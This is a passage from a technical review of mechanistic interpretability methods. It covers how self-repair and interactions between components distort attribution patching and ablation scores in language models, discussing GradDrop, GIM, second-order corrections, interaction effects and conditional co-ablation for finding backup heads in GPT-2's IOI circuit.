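For head H in the toy example, the eraser responds in proportion to what H writes, so the gradient includes the eraser's full −0.4. If the backup starts writing only when H is almost gone, a small change to H does not affect the backup, which therefore adds nothing to the gradient. Attribution patching would then give H a score of 0.6, its net contribution in the intact model, whereas ablation gives 0.3.

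### How opposing effects produce a false negative

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and later components would restore 0.9 of it, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the later response by 10%, attribution patching gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is a tenth of the true total effect.

Kramár and colleagues worry more about such false negatives than about inflated scores, because they use attribution patching to choose candidates and then ablate only the highest-ranked ones. The ablation would show that a candidate's score is too high, but they never test components that rank too low to be chosen.

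Their remedy, GradDrop, prevents the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time. For a model with $L$ layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Choose a layer and run a backward pass with the gradient at that layer's output set to zero. Gradients still flow along the residual stream and through the other layers.
3. Calculate the attribution patching estimate for every component from these gradients.
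4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer.
5. For each component, add the absolute values of its $L$ estimates and divide by $L-1$.

The divisor is $L-1$ because one of the passes blocks the component's own layer and gives the component a score of zero. Blocking a later layer has the same effect on the gradient as freezing that layer at its original output.

Suppose the whole response in the example above comes from one later layer of a 12-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is 1.10 ÷ 11 = 0.10, ten times the original estimate. It matches the true total effect only by coincidence, since a 24-layer model would give about 0.05. GradDrop scores are useful for ranking components, but they don't measure the size of an effect, and taking absolute values discards its sign.

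GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranking of the three misjudged neurons described earlier, which have direct-to-total ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The third neuron has no direct effect, but GradDrop can also separate indirect effects that cancel each other, as long as they pass through different layers.

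Three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence, and GradDrop's benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts. A component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a clear effect on another, so averaging already keeps it from being overlooked. They recommend GradDrop for studying a single pair of prompts but do not recommend it for larger sets.

### Why an attention score can lose its gradient

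Gradients can also vanish inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls the cause attention self-repair. Unlike the self-repair in earlier sections, this compensation takes place between positions that one head attends to and does not require a later component to respond.

A head gives each position $j$ a score $a_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights $s_j$ that sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the positions' values, which hold the information it can copy. Let $z$ be the model's output and $g_j=\partial z/\partial s_j$ the rate at which it changes with weight $j$. Raising one score increases its own weight and reduces all the others:

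$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j}=s_j(1-s_j),\qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j}=-s_k s_j \quad (k\neq j).$$

Adding up the effects on $z$, and using the fact that $1-s_j$ is the sum of the other weights, gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

Each term is small if the other position has little weight or if the two positions contribute equally. Take weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and let $z$ be the head's output. Then $g$ is 1, 1 and 0, and the gradient of the first score is

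$$0.5\,\big[0.5\,(1-1)+0\,(1-0)\big]=0.$$

The first position supplies half of the output, but the gradient of the output with respect to its score is zero. Ablating that score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both positions' scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. The prisoner still dies if one soldier is stopped, so neither soldier appears responsible.

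The vanishing gradient also affects earlier components that help determine where the head attends, because their gradients pass through the scores.

To see how common the pattern is, the researchers examined the most important 1% of attention weights and counted cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and contributed almost equally. Every input contained such cases, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. They had selected these cases for redundancy, so the comparison confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour depends on it.

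### The three changes in GIM

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. GIM takes about as much compute as ordinary attribution patching.

The first change recalculates the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. This evens out the weights, so positions with different values have more influence on the gradient. Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0. The table compares the gradient estimates with the true drop in the head's output from lowering one or both of the high scores to 0.

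| | One score lowered | Both lowered |
|---|---|---|
| True drop | 0.009 | 0.324 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | 0.119 | 0.237 |

The higher temperature brings the estimate much closer to the joint effect and takes it further from the single effect. (The last row puts the new weights into the gradient formula. Dividing by the temperature as well would halve both estimates without changing this conclusion.)

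Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the softmax exactly for each altered key or query, then use gradients for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives 0.009 for a key that controls one score and 0.324 for a query that controls both, matching the effect of each individual intervention. The method takes less compute than two extra forward passes and accounted for most of their improvement on attention components.

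GIM's second change holds the normalisation scale constant in the backward pass, which removes the rescaling described in the previous section from the estimate.

The third change halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose a query is $4X$ and a key is $5X$, with $X=3$. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting $X$ to zero removes 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 in $X$ gives 360. This estimate counts the input's contribution twice, once through the query and once through the key, and halving corrects it. GIM halves gradients where the model multiplies queries by keys or attention weights by values, and in MLPs that multiply two signals. But if a component affects only the query, the ordinary gradient of the product is already correct and halving makes it too small. Edin and colleagues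 acknowledge that the rule oversimplifies for individual components.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a set of importance scores identifies circuits. Here the scores are for edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient formula to edges, and GIM uses EAP with GIM's altered gradients.

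For a circuit $C$, the full model $N$ and a logit difference $m$, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores the same as the full model. The benchmark builds circuits $C_k$ that keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% to 100%, and summarises them in two ways:

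$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Higher is better for the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and lower is better for the circuit-model distance (CMD). The table gives averages over four models and a range of tasks, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. EAP-IG-inputs averages gradients at several points between the original input and its counterfactual.

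| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM's large lead on CPR disappears on CMD. A CPR above 1 requires circuits that outperform the full model, which they can do by leaving out edges that lower the right answer's score. In the IOI task, for example, a circuit without the negative name movers could have a larger logit difference than GPT-2 small. GIM's CPR of 2.13 therefore shows that it is good at finding edges that help the answer, but not that its circuits match the model's behaviour more closely.

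Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM scores highest on CPR because it is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. The CMD test ranks edges only by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. Edin and colleagues object that this penalises a method for correctly detecting strong negative edges, since including these edges can push a small circuit's score well below the full model's. CPR has the opposite bias, because it rewards a method for leaving out negative edges that the model uses.

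The researchers removed each change in turn to measure its contribution, using scores for input tokens instead of circuit edges because this took less computation. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when they replace the highest-scoring tokens first, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the fall when they start with the lowest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. The results are averages over six datasets and five models.

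| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Removing the higher temperature, the change designed for attention self-repair, reduces GIM's performance very little. The other two changes provide most of the benefit, although they work best together. For Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions, adding only the frozen scale or only the higher temperature left comprehensiveness at about 0.09, halving alone raised it to 0.44, and all three raised it to 0.59. Edin and colleagues expect these results to apply to circuits too, but the experiment does not test that. There is little evidence so far that GIM does well on the benchmark because it corrects attention self-repair.

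### Adding a second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to match the effect of a single ablation more closely. For a change $\delta=\tilde c_i-c_i$ in one component's output and a measure of performance $M$, they add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(c_i+\delta)-M(c_i)\approx \nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which describe how the gradient changes as the component's output changes. Building this matrix would take a lot of computation, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass can compute. The whole calculation takes almost three times as long as attribution patching.

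Most of the error being corrected comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the activation function alone was worse than none.

A single correction can overshoot when the change is large. A multi-step version divides the change into equal parts and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. In theory, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

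| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |

Five steps helped in all four cases but left most of the error on factual recall. The single step made Pythia-410M's scores much worse.

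Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

To save computation, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components whose second-order term is large relative to the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off ratio of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

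An approach that takes less computation is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to adjust the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. They ablate a small sample of components, calculate the median error and add it to the remaining estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to ablate the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%.

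### Single ablation or joint ablation?

Both corrections treat the result of a real ablation as the truth, but that result already includes the effect of self-repair. A perfect correction would therefore give head H a score of 0.3, although it writes 1.0. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests. A component could look unimportant because of compensation and not be counted as a false negative. GradDrop may partly offset this, since one of its passes blocks the layer that compensates.

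GIM does badly in the table above, perhaps because it is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task Zhang and Wang tested. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M with a different error measure, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its accuracy on single effects also depends on the error measure.

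The benchmark tests a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once, so its scores also depend on how edges interact, which single-edge effects leave out. On the six combinations of model and task that both papers report, GIM had a higher CPR than the five-step correction on five and tied on the sixth, while neither had a consistently better CMD. Even exact single-edge measurements don't guarantee a better circuit. Edin and colleagues include results for a method that makes these measurements by ablating each edge on its own. It matched GIM on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for GIM.

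In the second-order formula, the joint effect of ablating components 1 and 2 includes an extra term, $\delta_1^{\top}H_{12}\delta_2$, for the interaction between them. Zhang and Wang leave such terms out because the number of pairs grows too quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs. They state that their correction does not address whether a circuit is complete. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate effect estimates for single components do not imply that a circuit is faithful.

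The choice of target can even reverse which score seems wrong. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort sequences of numbers, then compared gradients with ablation effects on sequences longer than those in training. Their rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. Ye calls components with large gradients and small ablation effects "Gradient Bloats". In the sorting models, ablating one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

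Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares the loss from a whole group with the average loss from one member. Four components acting independently would together lower accuracy by about 12 points, so the true excess is smaller, though still large. Ye also measures gradient size with respect to the model's weights, which differs from attribution patching, and does not study pretrained language models. Even so, the gradients overrate these components only if single ablation is the standard, and if joint ablation is the standard, the single-ablation scores are misleading.

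Edin and colleagues accept that the right effect to estimate "depends on the causal question being asked". They argue for estimating the joint effect if an intervention would change several interacting attention scores, and the single effect otherwise. GIM assumes that every intervention changes all the interacting scores, because the researchers have no practical way to trace which scores in later layers a given change would affect. They call this assumption naive.

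GIM also corrects for only some kinds of compensation. Its higher temperature accounts for positions that can replace each other within one attention head. None of its changes accounts for a separate backup head that becomes active after an ablation, or stops a later eraser from reducing the score of the component it opposes. In the IOI task, compensation for the name movers comes largely from other heads, so a researcher would still need to ablate or freeze those heads directly.

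## How does a component's importance depend on what else is ablated?

An ablation score measures a component's effect while the rest of the model is in one particular state. If a researcher uses a different prompt or ablates something else first, the same component can have a much larger effect or the opposite effect. This dependence explains why noising and denoising often give different results, and researchers can use it to search for backup components.

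### The interaction effect

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to the interaction effect, which takes four runs to measure. In the notation below, the first subscript is the prompt the model reads and the second is the prompt that supplied the component's output, with $c$ for clean and $x$ for corrupted. $Y$ is the logit difference or another measure of performance.

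$$\text{noising}=Y_{cc}-Y_{cx},\qquad \text{denoising}=Y_{xc}-Y_{xx}$$

The interaction effect is the noising result minus the denoising result:

$$\mathrm{INT}=Y_{cc}-Y_{cx}-Y_{xc}+Y_{xx}.$$

Denoising therefore measures only what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction. Here "indirect" means that the input affects the answer through the component, so the effect includes whatever the component writes directly to the logits. The noising result is thus the component's total effect, as defined earlier. In the successor-head study, by contrast, "indirect effect" meant only the part of a component's effect that passes through later components.

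The toy example shows how the interaction arises. Suppose the corrupted prompt does not contain the correct name, so H, the backup and the eraser all write nothing and the logit is 0. Restoring H's clean output adds 1.0 to the logit, and the eraser removes 0.4 of that. Restoring G, which only passes the name's position to the other heads, adds nothing because the prompt has no correct name to copy.

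| Component | $Y_{cc}$ | $Y_{cx}$ | $Y_{xc}$ | $Y_{xx}$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| G | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

H's self-repair was 0.7, but its interaction effect is only −0.3, which is the backup's share. The eraser adds nothing to the interaction effect because it removes 40% of what H writes on both prompts. If the eraser worked only when the right name was in the text, restoring H would raise the logit by 1.0 and the interaction effect would be −0.7. The interaction effect therefore captures only responses that differ between the two prompts, so its size is not an estimate of self-repair.

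### Interaction effects in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pairing an IOI prompt with a version from the same template that uses three unrelated names. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
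| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

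Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of it, and the head ranks 12th under noising. Head 9.6 ranks second under denoising but third from last under noising, because the model does better on average without this head's output.

Both causes of self-repair probably contribute to head 9.9's interaction. On the clean prompt, when the head is ablated, the backups can compensate and the negative name movers can suppress the correct name less. On the corrupted prompt, the correct name does not appear, so the negative name movers have no earlier copy of it to attend to and may leave most of the restored output unsuppressed. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

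The denoising effect also varied a lot between prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation across pairs was larger than its average size.

### What makes the interaction large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth measure of performance,

$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B .$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything else in the residual stream at that point. $\bar H$ contains the second derivatives of the measure, averaged over the region between the four runs. This term resembles the cross term that second-order attribution patching leaves out, but is exact.

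The interaction is zero if either the component or its surroundings stay the same between the prompts. It is also zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, as it does when a researcher fixes every later output and the normalisation scale. A direct effect measured this way therefore contains no interaction.

The formula also explains why the choice of corrupted prompt matters. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

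Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because they know the right circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models, so a method could succeed on them without handling interactions and still fail on a trained model.

### Why denoising is not a general fix

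Since noising understates the name movers' importance, a researcher might use denoising instead. This would also raise the ranks of the four documented backups that behave much like name movers, from between 15th and 128th under noising to between 4th and 12th under denoising.

However, denoising misses nearly all of the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high, at 19th. These heads signal which name is repeated, and that signal changes the answer only if later heads can act on it. In the corrupted prompt no name repeats, so a single restored head acts without the others that normally support it. Even if its signal reached the name movers, they would have neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy.

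Using more similar prompts makes the two methods agree but does not solve the problem. When the names are merely swapped, the interactions almost disappear, and noising then ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second under noising when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the interaction as a diagnostic and argue against trying to eliminate it. Someone who has already run noising needs only one more run per component to measure it. A large value suggests that the score would change with the prompt. It doesn't show which other components are responsible, because the corrupted prompt changes all of them at once.

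### Interactions between particular components

To find out which components depend on each other, a researcher can ablate them separately and together. Let $Y(T)$ be the performance with the set $T$ ablated. The interaction between components $A$ and $B$ is the loss from ablating both, minus the two separate losses:

$$I(A,B)=Y(A)+Y(B)-Y(A,B)-Y(\varnothing).$$

For a larger set, the same idea gives

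$$I(T)=-\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y(R),$$

where the sum runs over every subset of $T$, including the empty one. This is the part of the joint loss that no smaller group accounts for. The loss from ablating a whole set equals the sum of the single losses plus the interactions of every pair, triple and larger group within it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from a different task in GPT-2 small. In a typical prompt, an event lasts from the year 1732 to the year 17, and the model should continue with a number above 32. The measure is the average logit of the correct endings minus that of the incorrect ones. Mean-ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers this measure by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so their interaction is +0.216. Each MLP therefore matters more when the other is ablated, and single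 ablations understate the effect of removing both.

In the toy example, H's interaction is +0.3 with the backup and +0.4 with the eraser. Together they equal H's self-repair of 0.7.

Pairwise ablations can miss interactions among three or more components. In the earlier example, without the eraser, two backups can each supply 0.3, but the second does so only if the first has not. Ablating H causes a drop of 0.7. Ablating either backup along with H still causes a drop of 0.7, and ablating only the backups has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three causes a drop of 1.0. The additional 0.3 comes from an interaction among all three components.

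Interpreting the sign of an interaction also requires care. A negative interaction often means that one component feeds another, so ablating one does less damage when the other is already ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, and all 36 interactions were negative.

A positive interaction can mean that one component backs up the other, but it can also have other causes. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62, although neither head replaces the other. This suggests that the negative heads depend on S-inhibition to identify the name they suppress. Similarly, the toy eraser has a positive interaction with H because it has nothing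 to oppose once H is ablated.

### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every group of components quickly becomes impractical. Gong and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from a primary set, the components whose backups the researcher wants to find. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much each remaining component's ablation effect grows once the primary set is missing:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

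Here $S$ is the primary set, $u$ is the candidate and $z_M$ is the full list of logits with the set $M$ ablated. The function $\mathcal E$ converts a list of logit changes $v$ into a single size:

$$\mathcal E(v)=\text{average of}\ \sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2,\qquad \bar v=\sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and the average is over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The score doesn't require the researcher to specify a right answer.

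Because $\mathcal E$ measures size and ignores direction, the score can separate backups from erasers. In the toy example, using the squared logit change in place of $\mathcal E$, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 0.3 when H is missing, for a score of 0.09, while the eraser's effect shrinks from −0.4 to 0, for a score of −0.16. The signed interaction was positive for both. However, a component that switches from harming the answer to helping it by a smaller amount can get a negative score, even though it has started to compensate.

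The method needs two shared runs over the prompts, one intact and one with the primary set ablated, plus two runs for each candidate. For the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers, that makes 284 runs in total. Scoring took about 6 seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using 48 prompts.

Gong and colleagues prove that when the primary set is ablated, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and one or more members of that set. With three name movers, there are seven such terms. Conditional co-ablation measures their total in a few runs but not the individual terms, so terms with opposite signs can cancel.

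### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that scores computed from the intact model can fail completely. Suppose the logits depend on a primary path $q$ and a backup $b$ through the quantity

$$q+(1-q)\,b ,$$

where $q$ is 1 when the primary path is present and 0 when it is missing. A third component, $n$, is active but affects nothing.

When $q=1$, the quantity is 1 regardless of the backup $b$, so ablating $b$ has no effect and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$. If $b$ and $n$ also have equal activations, any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must rate them equally. When $q=0$, the quantity equals $b$, so ablating $b$ removes the whole contribution, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

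The proof applies only to a perfectly dormant backup, but real backups usually do something in the intact model. It also covers only scores computed for each component by itself, so a method that compares components with each other might still find the backup without ablating anything.

### How well the method recovers the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested several scores on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small, using the three name movers as the primary set. The table lists each score's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

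| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Change in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution | Both | 0.971 |

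Conditional co-ablation achieves 0.941, compared with 0.665 for GradDrop, the best of the standard importance scores computed in the intact model. Measuring each head only after removing the name movers gives only 0.758, because that score is also high for heads that were already important before the removal. Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head before and after the removal, and a gradient method that makes the same comparison does almost as well.

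Two scores computed from the intact model also do about as well. Neither conflicts with the proof, because co-activation uses a relationship between heads and the attention score requires knowing what a name mover does. The highest figure in the table is partly circular, since Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads by a similar measure.

Although the AUC is high, only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and the top 20 contain about six. Some of the others may be backups that nobody has labelled.

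The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to task performance and in how far they shifted the output probabilities. When these groups replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore does more than find heads that become important after any similar disturbance.

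The ranking identifies backup heads better when the primary set is incomplete than when it includes unrelated heads. A single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three name movers lowered it to 0.74. Depth explains little of the result. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but ranking only the heads in those layers still gave an AUC of 0.909.

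The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much repair each head contributed, which they measured by freezing the head. They used four kinds of primary set and three prompt forms for each. The average rank correlation was 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but never strong. By primary set, it was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads.

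Part of the disagreement may arise because freezing counts an eraser as contributing to repair, while conditional co-ablation gives it a lower score, as in the toy example. Even so, the correlation for the name movers is low enough that the score is better suited to suggesting candidates than to estimating how much repair each one does.

### Some documented backups barely respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the same eight heads individually, and their results complicate the idea of a backup. The table's last column shows how much more each head contributes to the logit difference once the three name movers are ablated.

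| Head | Behaviour | Interaction with the whole prompt | Interaction with the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.100 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | −0.146 | +0.017 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | −0.132 | +0.097 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | −0.368 | −0.015 |
| 9.7 | Writes negatively | +0.181 | +0.028 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | −0.074 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.015 | +0.066 |
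| 11.2 | Favours "John" | +0.002 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers barely change when the name movers are missing, although all four have a negative interaction with the prompt, which might suggest that they stand in for the name movers. Head 11.2 responds most, even though its interaction with the prompt is practically zero. It lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 without the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about 80% of the total increase across the eight heads.

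A negative interaction with the prompt means that the head's output makes less difference when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. This does not show that the head is a backup, because later components could be compensating for it. In the toy example, H has a negative interaction even though it is the component that gets replaced.

Head 9.0 comes too early in the model to react, but heads 10.1 and 10.10 could react to the two name movers in layer 9.

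These results are hard to compare with the AUC of 0.941 because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation and measured the logit difference, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and measured the whole output distribution. Gong and colleagues also found that less than 1% of each backup's effect lay in the direction that separates the two names, so a head's influence on the output could grow considerably without much change in the logit difference.

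Backups may also compensate for each other. When Gong and colleagues ablated all eight together, the logit difference fell by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 when the name movers had also been ablated. With the name movers ablated, the losses from ablating each backup separately sum to only about 0.82. Any method that tests one candidate at a time will miss some of the backups' combined effect.

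The labels are another source of doubt because the list of eight depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The AUC therefore measures agreement with that list more than success at finding everything that compensates. Gong and colleagues also tested the ranking on their independently chosen group of five heads, which partly overlaps with the list, and got an AUC of 0.983.

### Measuring a head in every combination

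With few enough components, a researcher can test every combination. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, mean-ablating each of the 1,024 subsets. The table shows how much restoring a head raises the logit difference when the other nine are ablated, in the least favourable combination, and in the most favourable one.

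| Head | Role | Lowest | Other nine ablated | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

Head 8.6 helps in every combination, but its effect ranges from 0.32 to 1.82. Each name mover helps in some combinations and does harm in others. Aghilar and colleagues connect head 9.6's effect of −1.21 with backup behaviour. But pure redundancy would only reduce a head's effect to zero, so something else must make head 9.6's output harmful in that combination. For instance, it might copy "John" when there isn't enough S-inhibition.

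They argue that a single signed score cannot describe such a head, because it combines what the head always adds, what other components can replace, and what the head adds only in cooperation with them. Their proof uses three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs does not help predict the output without the third. Some standard pairwise scores are zero in this case, so they do not show the cooperation. Others spread it over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter.

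Their pairwise scores use the opposite sign from the formula above, so positive means cooperation. The scores are consistent with cooperation between induction and S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383 for cooperation in the most favourable setting and 0.003 for redundancy. The three pairs of name movers score 0.272 for cooperation and 0.165 for redundancy, so as a class these heads show both.

### Shapley values

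The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, summarises all the combinations in one number by averaging. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the parts of a neural network. For $n$ components, the value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{R}\frac{V(R\cup\{i\})-V(R)}{\binom{n-1}{|R|}},$$

where $R$ runs over every set of other components and $V(R)$ is the model's performance when only $R$ remains. An equivalent procedure is to ablate all the components, restore them one at a time in a random order, note how much each one adds, and average over all orders.

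| Toy component | Loss when ablated alone | Shapley value | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Eraser | −0.4 | −0.20 | −0.4 |
| Backup | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

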